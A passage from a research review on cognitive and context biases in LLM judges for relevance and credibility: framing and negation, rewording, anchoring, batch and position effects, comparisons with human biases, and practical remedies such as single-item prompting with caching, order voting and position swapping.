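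Very few experiments have applied this test to LLM judges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, describe theirs as the first. They had 14 models judge 1,000 answers to factual questions, once with "is the ANSWER truthful" in the prompt and once with "is the ANSWER not truthful". The models also judged whether texts were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether a chatbot's response gave concrete help with a prohibited goal. The table shows how often some of the models contradicted themselves, as a percentage of items.

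| Model | Truthfulness | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 59.5 |

The truthfulness task is close to a credibility judgment, and every model gave contradictory answers on some items. Randomness explains little of this, since GPT-5-mini's decisions disagreed on only 0.8 per cent of items across three runs with identical prompts.

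Most of the models' contradictions didn't lean strongly towards "yes" or "no". GPT-5 gave slightly too many "no" answers, by 1.38 percentage points averaged over the tasks. A judge that leans towards "no" finds fewer answers truthful when asked if they are truthful than when asked if they are not. For GPT-5, the two wordings differ by about 2.8 points on average. Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards "no" by 18.22 points, so the choice of wording would change its results much more. The Llama models leaned towards "yes".

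Confusion over negative questions may explain some of the contradictions, but not all of them. A small model that answers "no" to "is it not truthful?" may mean that the answer isn't truthful. But when GPT-5 judged a response about stealing from a charity under both wordings, its reading of the text changed along with its verdict. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, it answered "no" because the description was too vague. Asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, it also answered "no", because the response described a specific tactic.

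Each prompt contained one item, so batching can't be the cause. The effect also isn't much like using evidence, unless a negative question counts as a hint that the person asking has doubts. It is uncertain whether the effect resembles a human bias. The classic experiments on people described the same outcomes as gains or losses. Hwang and colleagues point out that they tested negation instead, and their study had no human participants.

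One task in Jhang's experiments is closer to a classic framing task. The prompt gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups, and the model had to calculate the overall chance of success, which was the same in both versions. Asking for a weight with each estimate widened the gap between the two versions by 3.88 percentage points, so the size of a framing effect can depend on the form of answer requested.

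### Rewording without negation

Judges also change their verdicts when the new wording isn't negative. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" For each judge, they measured how often its verdicts agreed across the two wordings, then subtracted how often its verdicts agreed when they repeated one wording exactly.

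Rewording factual statements reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points. That is about as large as the contradictions Hwang and colleagues found in GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on questions from the same source. The two experiments used different models, but the similarity suggests that, in strong models, some of the apparent effect of negative framing may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Hwang and colleagues compared their two wordings with exact repeats but not with a neutral rewording, so they can't separate the effect of negative framing from that of rewording in general.

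Design mistakes in negative questions can also create disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

When the judges picked the more relevant of two passages, rewording reduced agreement by 3.4 points. The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. After accounting for similarities between models from the same company, they could not establish that the effect on relevance exceeded 2 points.

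Graded relevance labels may be less stable than these choices between two passages. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points. Converting the ratings to high or low shrank the drop to 7.4 points, so having more grades to choose from caused much of the instability. A relevance scale from 0 to 3 has the same weakness to some degree.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, tested relevance grades directly. They used 72 prompts, half written by people and half by language models, to collect yes-or-no labels, grades and choices between two passages for TREC queries. They concluded that grades were the most sensitive to the prompt, but their published variances suggest otherwise. With prompts written by people, the variance in GPT-4o's agreement with human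 labels was 0.098 for yes-or-no labels and 0.001 for grades. As with batching, agreement with human labels can stay the same while many individual labels change.

Some wording changes alter the question itself. *Identifying Key Terms in Prompts for Relevance Evaluation with GPT Models* (2024) found that asking whether a passage answers the query worked better than asking whether it is relevant. A passage can be relevant without containing the answer, so a judge should sometimes respond differently to the two questions.

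The wording of the passage, like that of the question, can affect the judgment. Yu and colleagues rewrote passages while trying to preserve their meaning, and found that summarizing a passage consistently lowered its relevance grade. Lengthening passages raised low grades but could reduce high ones. A summary may omit a detail that answers the query, so some of the lower grades could be correct.

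### Loaded questions about facts

No experiment described here tests an LLM judge by asking whether a passage is relevant and then whether the same passage is irrelevant. The closest evidence on fact-checking comes from studies of models that answer questions or search for evidence.

*FramingQA* (2026) builds the right answer or a wrong one into factual questions about law, medicine, finance or robotics. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question changed. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) applies a similar design to medicine, with 11,776 questions about 368 pairs of treatments and conditions. Some questions assume the treatment works, and others, such as "How ineffective is X for Y?", assume it doesn't. The models have to answer from the evidence supplied, so researchers could run the same test on a credibility judge by asking it for a rating.

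In a full fact-checking system, a slanted instruction may affect the search for evidence more than the verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system in which Llama 3.1 8B first writes an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, which the system then uses to search for real evidence. They tested 500 claims, instructing the model to write in support of the claim, against it or in a balanced way, and kept the rest of the system the same. About half of the retrieved evidence changed with the instruction, but the final verdicts shifted by no more than about 4 per cent. The model sometimes refused to write in support of a claim it treated as false, which tilted the search towards evidence against such claims.

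## Whether model biases match human ones and shrink in stronger models

An irrelevant number can shift the judgments of both people and language models. This loose resemblance doesn't show that a model will go wrong in the same cases as a person, or that a remedy developed for people will work on it. Nor does it show whether the problem will fade as models improve.

### What would count as a human-like bias

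A model's bias closely matches a human one if it has the same direction and a similar size, varies similarly between judges, and grows or shrinks under the same conditions.

The easiest check is whether a model's bias runs in the same direction as the human one. A match is only weak evidence that the two are related, because a shift with an unrelated cause would run in the human direction about half the time. Comparing the sizes of the biases requires a common measure, such as the anchoring index.

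Variation between people matters because an average can hide opposite reactions. In Liu and He's study, for example, the worse article made misinformation about hydroxychloroquine more credible to people with an opinion about the drug and less credible to people without one. A model that didn't react at all would match the human average without resembling either group.

Researchers can test whether the conditions that weaken a bias in people also weaken it in a model. In Eickhoff's anchoring test, misleading information no longer reduced crowd workers' accuracy when they saw the text first. A model with the same bias should also do better in that order.

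Each of these comparisons needs a human baseline, ideally from people who do the same task with the same materials. An older published result usually supports a comparison of a bias's direction but not its size. Many experiments have no baseline at all, and human labels can't substitute for one. Xie and Alanwar, for example, compared their models' grades with human labels, but nobody knows how much those labels would have changed if the people had graded the items in different batches.

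| Judgment | Experiment | Change in what the model saw | Effect on the model's scores | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Chen and colleagues | Poor earlier passages instead of excellent ones | Mostly higher | Older experiment with other documents |
| Credibility | Liu and He | A less credible article beside the target | Often higher, sometimes lower | 540 people, same articles |
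| Harm, student answers, star ratings | Xie and Alanwar | A new random batch | No common direction | None |
| Quality | Kapetanovic and colleagues | A low score from an earlier round | Lower for seven of eight models | None |

Only Liu and He tested people on the same materials, and those people showed no overall effect.

### Poor texts raise scores, but low scores lower them

A general pull towards whatever came before can't explain why poor neighbouring texts mostly raised the models' scores while low earlier scores lowered them.

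People show something like the same split. Scholer and colleagues found contrast, while experiments on anchoring found a pull towards the number. But Shokouhi and colleagues found assimilation after a Good or Perfect document. Their assessors had both read and labeled that document, so either the text or the label could have caused the shift.

Yao and colleagues separated the effect of earlier documents from the effect of their labels in models, but no experiment described here does so in people. Such an experiment would have to show people the same earlier documents with high labels, low labels and no labels.

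The two model experiments also differ in that Kapetanovic and colleagues presented the low score as one given to an earlier version of the same text, whereas Chen and colleagues' poor passages were separate texts. A model could therefore follow the low score because it looks like evidence about the text, and score a passage higher after poor ones because it grades passages relative to one another, without having learned either pattern from people.

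### Tests of many biases at once

Broader studies give models short decision problems adapted from psychology. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues produced 30,000 tests of 30 biases, set in 200 management scenarios. Each test has a neutral version and one that adds a trigger for the bias. In one test of anchoring, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a service. The version with the trigger first asks whether the share will be more than 87 per cent. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models tested.

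In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists' help, made 25 variations of each, and presented every variation at five levels of detail. In one framing scenario, the user has to choose between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. The second surgeon sounds better but has a higher mortality rate.

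The test produced more than 2.8 million responses. Averaged across the eight biases, the share of answers that matched the human bias ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

These percentages can make a model that is guessing look biased, because Knipper and colleagues didn't compare its answers with those it gives to a neutral version of the same scenario. In one scenario, people start laughing as the user enters a room, and the model has to decide whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model guessing at random would be counted as biased two-thirds of the time. The study also had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people would give biased answers.

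In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared each model's answers with and without a trigger. They define a bias as a systematic departure from a computable correct answer. The table shows their results for three models.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after a trigger such as an anchor, on a 100-point scale | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
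| Choices between two options that depended on their order | 30.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Correct "cannot be determined" answers to ambiguous questions about people | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| First option chosen in opinion questions (chance: 36.8%) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

The second row is the most relevant to LLM judges, which often compare two texts. The first row averages several biases, including anchoring and sunk costs, so it can't show whether any one of them went in the same direction as in humans. The last row doesn't fit the paper's own definition, since an opinion question has no correct answer, but a strong preference for the first option is still a problem.

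### When people take the same test

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas included whether to report unethical practices and whether to save water during a drought.

People often prefer doing nothing to taking an action that might cause harm, a tendency called omission bias. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. Both results held in a second study with 474 new participants and in a third that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

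*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for survey questions. People tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, but the models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

Some effects even run backwards. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases, and ran them on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The score for each test was

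*s = k × (mean answer with trigger − mean answer without trigger) / (number of options − 1)*

where *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. Anchoring averaged +0.163 and was positive in every model. Framing averaged −0.336 and was negative in every model, so the wording moved the answers, but in the opposite direction from people's.

Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) also had negative averages in all seven models, but the evidence for these three is weaker because each had only five tests. Kraishan suggests that developers' tuning may have pushed the models past neutrality, but did not test this. Malberg and colleagues had reported mostly human-like shifts from the same collection of tests. They tested older models and scored single answers, whereas Kraishan averaged ten.

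Other comparisons also find reversals. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models had to answer as individual survey respondents would in 16 experiments on bias. The sunk cost effect, which makes people more likely to continue with something they have already paid for, was reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash. None of the DeepSeek models reproduced the human framing effect.

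People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. Jhang found the opposite in newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When these models were given the outcome and asked to reconstruct an earlier prediction, they assigned the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they weren't given it. The test questions come from a public collection, so they may have been in the models' training data.

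Models can also make the same mistake as people, but less often. Jhang cites a 2026 experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues on the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either alone. GPT-5's judgments broke the rule 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for people.

Whether models share human biases therefore depends on the bias. Anchoring is the strongest candidate for a shared bias because it appears in the human direction across many models and tasks. Framing does not show this pattern, and a preference for one answer word has no clear human counterpart.

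### From decision problems to documents

Making a manager's budget decision is very different from judging search results. A decision problem is short, often resembles a famous experiment that the model may recognize from its training data, and contains one obvious trigger for bias. A relevance judge reads long passages and applies a grading scale, and whatever biases its judgment may be spread over many texts.

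Six models appear in both Knipper and colleagues' study and Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment on judges, so the anchoring results allow a rough check on whether one kind of test predicts the other. GPT-4.1 gave the fewest anchored answers in the decision scenarios, at 21 per cent, but as a judge it lowered its scores the most when the prompt contained a low earlier score. Llama 3.1 8B gave anchored answers 46 per cent of the time, yet its scores as a judge showed no clear change. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

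Six models are too few to establish that the two kinds of anchoring are unrelated, and the experiments measured them differently. Still, a developer choosing a judge shouldn't assume that a good result on decision problems will carry over to judging documents. Decision problems can help identify which biases to test, but measuring how large those biases are in relevance or credibility judgments requires an experiment with documents.

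A low bias score also doesn't guarantee good judgment. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that some human biases are useful adaptations. For example, a physician may describe a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, so a patient who responds to the wording isn't necessarily making a mistake. The argument applies better to source labels, which can be evidence, than to the order of documents in a batch, which usually carries no such information.

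### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models are less biased, up to a point. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, the share of biased answers from the Qwen2.5 models fell from 57.3 per cent with 0.5 billion parameters to 38.9 per cent with 7 billion and 30.6 per cent with 32 billion, then stayed at 30.6 per cent with 72 billion. Some of the early improvement may be because the larger models guessed less. Size made little difference to the tendency to judge by stereotypes, such as picking the person in smart trousers as the therapist. The smallest model showed this bias in 57.2 per cent of its answers and the largest in 59.5 per cent.

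Size is not a cure on judging tasks either, since even Xie and Alanwar's larger models were sensitive to the batch.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They might be expected to show less bias, because psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. Knipper and colleagues saw a clear gain from reasoning only on framing, though their figures suggest a wider benefit for some models. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B gave fewer biased answers than Qwen2.5 32B on all eight biases, averaging 20.0 per cent against 30.6. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did no better overall than Llama 3.3 70B, at 26.2 per cent against 26.0.

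Kraishan tested the idea more directly by comparing each reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason, or with the same model with its reasoning turned off. The size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger in the reasoning models, by 0.031 on average, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts either, though the experiment covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning at the highest setting, out of a possible 8,192. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every setting that allowed reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

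Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that reasoning reduces some biases in models' answers. The study followed up Cheung and colleagues' work with ten newer models and 1.35 million trials. An ordinary yes-or-no question mixes the effects of the answer word, its position and whether it affirms the question. Huang separated these effects by reversing the question, changing the order of the answers and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

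On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", with −0.70 due to the word itself and −0.21 to its position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08, so a standard test would have found almost no bias. With neutral labels, however, Luna had a bias of 0.42 towards the answer that affirmed the question. If this carries over to relevance judgments, Luna would tend to call a passage relevant when asked if it is relevant, and irrelevant when asked if it is irrelevant.

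Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall pull by 0.70. It also reduced Luna's preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22 but barely changed the result of the standard test. Claude Opus 5 had several biases with reasoning off but only small ones at its highest reasoning setting. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it would have.

Findings on anchoring are just as mixed. Jhang cites two studies in which reasoning models were less anchored, and one by Lou and Sun (2026) in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. Together, the results give developers some reason to avoid very small models, but no reason to assume a larger or newer one is free of a particular bias.

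### Pretraining and later tuning

If models learned their biases from people, they could have done so during pretraining or later tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traced biases mainly to pretraining. Itay Itzhak and colleagues finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeated this with three random seeds, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases.

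They compared the two influences using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction dataset, and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups were only weakly distinct.

OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so comparing them can't separate the effects of training data and architecture. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which makes the result more convincing, although all four models are small and old.

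Cheung and colleagues' final study seems to suggest the opposite. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that these biases were caused by tuning the model towards what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

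The two findings are compatible because tuning can be necessary for a bias to appear even if pretraining largely determines its direction. In some of Itzhak and colleagues' tests, the pretrained models showed almost no bias until they were tuned. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most models' biases kept the direction associated with their pretraining. Cheung and colleagues also studied a different kind of tuning, because chatbots are trained on human preferences as well as on example answers.

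This complicates Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models learned to judge relevance with human biases. The yes–no bias appeared after tuning, so human feedback can apparently create a bias that people don't have. Neither study tested relevance or credibility judgments, so the origin of threshold priming remains unknown.

### The models of late 2026

Tests of context effects on relevance are particularly out of date, since the threshold priming experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Credibility tests are more recent. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had Gemini 3.6 Flash and four open-weight models, including Qwen3-14B, rate false notices and then decide whether to act on them. Gemini rated false notices about logistics as not very credible but still carried out 48 per cent of the requested actions. A model's credibility rating therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will act on the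 information.

That study tested whether models treat false information as true and act on it, not whether a neighbouring article or an irrelevant score changes their ratings. Jhang tested newer models, but on estimates and probability judgments. None of the experiments described here tested the leading models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, on relevance or credibility. Size, reasoning and release date have affected bias unevenly in earlier models, so the older results can't show whether these three have the same biases, weaker ones or different ones.

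## Reducing bias by changing what the judge sees

If something in a prompt distorts a judgment, such as a publisher's name or an earlier score, a developer can often remove it. Passages in a batch have to appear in some order, however, so to reduce the effect of order the developer has to try several orders and combine the results. These remedies don't change the model, so they can be used with commercial models, but their costs differ greatly.

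### One item per prompt

A model that sees only one passage can't compare it with others. Splitting a session into shorter prompts doesn't prevent this comparison if each prompt still holds several articles, as in Liu and He's COVID-19 experiment. The main argument against grading passages one at a time has been the cost of repeating the instructions in every prompt, but prompt caching removes most of that cost.

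A model processing a prompt computes intermediate results that it uses for the text that follows. When many prompts open with the same instructions, the provider can store the results for this shared opening, called the prefix, and charge less for reusing them. The passage comes after the prefix, so the stored results contain nothing about any other passage.

Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the cost. Let *S* be the number of tokens in the instructions, *L* the number in one item, *k* the batch size, and *c* the price of a cached token as a share of the normal price. The input cost per item, in full-price tokens, is

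*cS + L* for one item per prompt with a cached prefix,

*S/k + L* for a batch without caching, and

*cS/k + L* for a batch with a cached prefix.

Single-item grading is therefore cheaper than an uncached batch when *c* is below 1/*k*. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching*, *c* is 0.1 for most Claude models, 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.1. At 0.05, separate prompts cost less than uncached batches of fewer than 20. Cached batches are always cheaper, but the difference is small when the passages are long.

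The saving depends on the layout of the prompt. All the shared text has to come before the item, so Xie and Alanwar's prompts, which put the request at the end, would need rearranging. Anthropic's automatic setting ends the stored section at the last block of the prompt. Here that block is the passage, which changes every time, so the developer would pay to store each prompt and never reuse one. The developer can avoid this by marking the end of the instructions as the end of the stored section.

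Providers also don't cache very short prefixes. The minimum is 512 tokens for the newest Claude models and 1,024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later. OpenAI points out that lengthening short instructions to the minimum can save money. If the minimum is *M* tokens, storing a token costs *w* times the normal price, reading it costs *r* times the normal price, and the developer sends *N* requests, lengthening pays when the original prefix is longer than

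*M × (r + (w − r) / N)*

With *M* = 1,024, *w* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.1, the threshold is about 220 tokens for 10 requests and 103 tokens for 20,000. A developer could fill the space with examples of each grade. The extra length may do little harm. When Pipal and colleagues padded a prompt from about 2,300 to 5,700 tokens with background text, all eight models remained as accurate as they were with the shorter prompt.

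A judge that grades items one at a time has nothing to compare them with and may give many of them the same grade, so they can't be ranked against each other. The four larger models that Xie and Alanwar tested put 36 to 52 per cent of the social-media comments on one level of the harm scale when grading them singly, and 21 to 39 per cent on that level when grading them in batches. Batching raised AUROC against the human labels on this task by 0.011 to 0.057.

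Most of the advantage of grading comments in batches disappeared when the researchers replaced the written grade with an average of all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Agreement for batches then ranged from 0.011 lower to 0.012 higher than for single comments. A model that writes "3" for two comments may have given a 4 a higher probability for one than for the other, and the weighted average keeps that difference. Developers can use this method only if they can access the model's probabilities.

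Single-item grading also leaves models sensitive to how the instructions are worded. Rewording the instructions changed 3.1 to 8.3 per cent of the five smaller models' single-item decisions about harm and student answers.

### Voting over orders and batches

A developer who wants to keep grading items in batches can grade each batch several times in different orders and take the majority decision for each item. Xie and Alanwar tested this by randomly dividing the items into batches twice and grading every batch in nine orders. They measured how often an item's majority decision differed between the two divisions.

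On the harm task, voting over several orders reduced the share of Qwen3-4B's decisions that flipped from 13.3 per cent with one order to 9.4 per cent with three, 8.0 per cent with five and 6.9 per cent with nine. Across the five models and two tasks, voting over nine orders left 52 to 60 per cent of the original flips and took nine times as much compute.

Averaging nine scores should leave about a third of the flips, because it cuts the variance from order and slot to a ninth, and the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the variance. But a majority vote loses information by counting a narrow "yes" the same as a clear "yes". Xie and Alanwar calculated that, for this reason alone, a majority vote over nine orders would leave 42 to 45 per cent of the flips.

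The rest of the shortfall comes from an item's neighbours, which stay the same when the batch is reordered. If they make the item look worse in every order, they affect all nine votes. Averaging the model's probabilities instead of its votes still left 49 to 60 per cent of the flips. The researchers estimate that even with unlimited orders, 4.5 to 8.9 per cent of all decisions would differ between the two divisions.

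Grading an item in several random batches and taking the majority decision also varies the items graded alongside it. Xie and Alanwar graded every item in fifteen such batches and compared the majority decision with the decision from grading the item alone. Decisions from one batch differed from the single-item decisions on 10.9 to 19.8 per cent of items, and the majority decisions still differed on 8.4 to 17.8 per cent.

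Voting removes variation between batches but not a shift that most batches share. Suppose a model calls a comment harmful when grading it alone but in only 30 per cent of random batches. A majority vote over fifteen batches then has only a 5 per cent chance of matching the single-item decision, compared with 30 per cent for one batch, because voting favours the result that most batches produce.

Some of the shared shift is a general change in strictness, which a developer can correct by moving the cut-off until batches flag as many items as single-item grading does. This correction roughly halved the disagreement for Gemma and Granite on the harm task, where both had flagged far fewer comments in batches. Across all models and tasks, however, it reduced the average disagreement only from 12.6 to 10.4 per cent.

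A grade that differs from the single-item grade isn't necessarily wrong, since the fifteen-batch majority was sometimes closer to the human labels. Finding out which procedure is more accurate for a given task requires labeled examples from that task.

### When batches improve the results

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* provides the strongest case for scoring passages in batches. Korikov and colleagues averaged repeated relevance scores, using GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro on a private collection of legal documents and two public TREC collections. In the larger test, the models scored 90 passages per query, either one at a time or in batches of 30, with the passages shuffled into new batches for every round. The table shows ranking quality as nDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

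| Collection and model | Single, 1 score | Single, mean of 15 | Batches, 1 score | Batches, mean of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, GPT-4o | 44.9 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| Legal, Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.8 | 43.5 | 34.9 | 41.3 |
| Legal, Nova Pro | 41.7 | 42.9 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| TREC 2019, GPT-4o | 69.8 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| TREC 2019, Claude 3 Sonnet | 66.4 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 71.9 |
| TREC 2019, Nova Pro | 67.7 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
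| TREC-COVID, GPT-4o | 78.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| TREC-COVID, Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.8 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 82.1 |
| TREC-COVID, Nova Pro | 80.0 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 84.3 |

Neither method was clearly better with one score per passage, but with fifteen, batches did better in eight of the nine comparisons, all except Claude 3 Sonnet on the legal documents. Batches of 90 did worse. GPT-4o reached only 45.1 on the legal documents after fifteen shuffled rounds, and near the end of these long batches the models' scores hardly separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

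Fifteen rounds of three batches take 45 prompts per query, half as many as grading 90 passages one at a time. But each passage appears in fifteen prompts, so the model processes much more input text.

Korikov and colleagues think batches help because varied prompts produce more varied scores to average. Batches may also help by breaking ties. A scale from 0 to 3 leaves many of the 90 passages tied, and averaging over different batches probably separates more of them than averaging over identical prompts.

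Frohmann and colleagues avoided most ties by using the probability-weighted grade. Scoring 20 passages per prompt instead of one made no measurable difference to ranking quality with a ranker they had trained on batches. But batches improved nDCG@10 by 0.043 when the task was to find passages that together answer a question, where one passage can show why another matters.

They also tested averaging on an untrained model, Qwen3-4B. Averaging over ten random orders raised nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.465, and the overlap between the sets of passages above a fixed cut-off rose from 0.44 to 0.71. Changing how passages were assigned to prompts achieved much of the gain in ranking quality without extra computation. The original procedure took 100 passages in the order of an earlier search and cut the list into five prompts, so strong passages shared a prompt with other strong ones, and a grade of 2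 in the first prompt meant something different from a 2 in the last. Dealing the passages out to the prompts in turn gave each prompt a mixture and raised nDCG@10 to 0.422, but it did not make the selected sets more stable.

Batches can also produce better training data. Frohmann and colleagues trained rankers to score passages one at a time, using labels made either in batches or singly. The rankers trained on batch labels scored 0.029 higher in nDCG@10. Rankings can be good on average even when individual decisions are as unstable as those Xie and Alanwar found, so the choice between batch and single judging depends on whether a developer needs a good ranking or a dependable label for each passage.

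### Swapping positions

When a judge compares two answers, the usual remedy for position bias is to ask it twice, swapping the order of the answers. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a developer accepts the verdict if it is the same both times and otherwise records a tie. This doubles the number of calls to the judge. A judge that always chose the second answer would produce only ties, so its preference could no longer decide a winner.

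The rule doesn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake in both orders, and it can discard a lot of information. In *BayesJudge*, order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs of summaries, and the model chose whichever summary came second in 273 of them. Some of these pairs may be close in quality, but recording them all as ties ignores slight differences.

A statistical correction can use more of the verdicts. *DIAL* (2026) builds on the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each answer a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. With a term for position, the log-odds that A beats B are

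*strength of A − strength of B + β* when A comes first, and

*strength of A − strength of B − β* when A comes second.

Averaging the two cancels *β*, the judge's preference for the first position. *DIAL* estimates such effects for several judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the results closer to human preferences. *BayesJudge* also estimates each judge's preference. Developers would have to repeat the estimate for new material, because a judge's preference can change with the task.

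Position can bias a judgment even when the prompt contains only one text. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines whether models favour grades at particular places in the list of options. Swapping works for two options but not for four or five, so the paper proposes repeating the judgment with the options rearranged until each grade has appeared equally often in each place. For a scale from 0 to 3, four prompts would be enough, with the options listed as 0123, 1230, 2301 and 3012.

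### Removing earlier scores and sources

Removing an earlier score is easy and stops the judge from copying it. The developer should also remove any note that the text is a revision, since the note alone lowered GPT-4.1's scores in one of Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests. But a model that grades items in a batch can always see the grades it has already written, so removing those requires grading each item separately.

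An earlier score can contain useful information. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate noisy judgments. A developer can keep this information by collecting both verdicts independently and comparing them outside the prompt. On the marketing messages in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 and the older classifier made some of their errors on different messages. A person could have corrected those errors by reviewing the messages on which the two verdicts differed.

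For relevance judgments, removing the publisher's name is equally easy, though a byline or a familiar style in the text may still reveal the source. For credibility judgments, hiding the source removes prejudice but also removes evidence about whether the text is reliable.

The University of Zurich press release on Germani and Spitale's work suggests running the same question twice, once with the source and once without. The difference between the two ratings measures how much the source label affected the rating, but someone still has to decide whether that effect was justified. If showing the source lowers an unknown clinic's page by a point, that may be sensible caution. If it lowers the rating of an argument about Taiwan because the author is Chinese, the rating without the source is probably the better one.

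The press release also suggests checking the results with a second model. This helps when the two models have different biases, but it helps less with a bias they share, such as the one against Chinese authors in Germani and Spitale's study.

### Sending ambiguous items to people

A small budget for human labels is more useful if people judge the items on which the model is least reliable. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* describes a range of such collaborations between people and models. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, 2024) applies the idea in a procedure called LARA. The model estimates the probability that each document is relevant, and LARA uses these estimates to choose the documents for which a human label would be most useful. It then uses the human labels to correct the model's probabilities for the remaining documents. On four TREC collections,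 LARA did better than the alternatives at almost every budget.

The correction step matters because a model's confidence only partly predicts which of its decisions are unstable. Xie and Alanwar counted a model as unsure about an item if, when grading it alone, it gave "yes" a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A new random batch changed 14 to 38 per cent of decisions on these items, but also 6 to 21 per cent on the others. Some models were unsure about very few items, as few as 2.4 per cent, so sending only those items to people would miss most of the unstable decisions.

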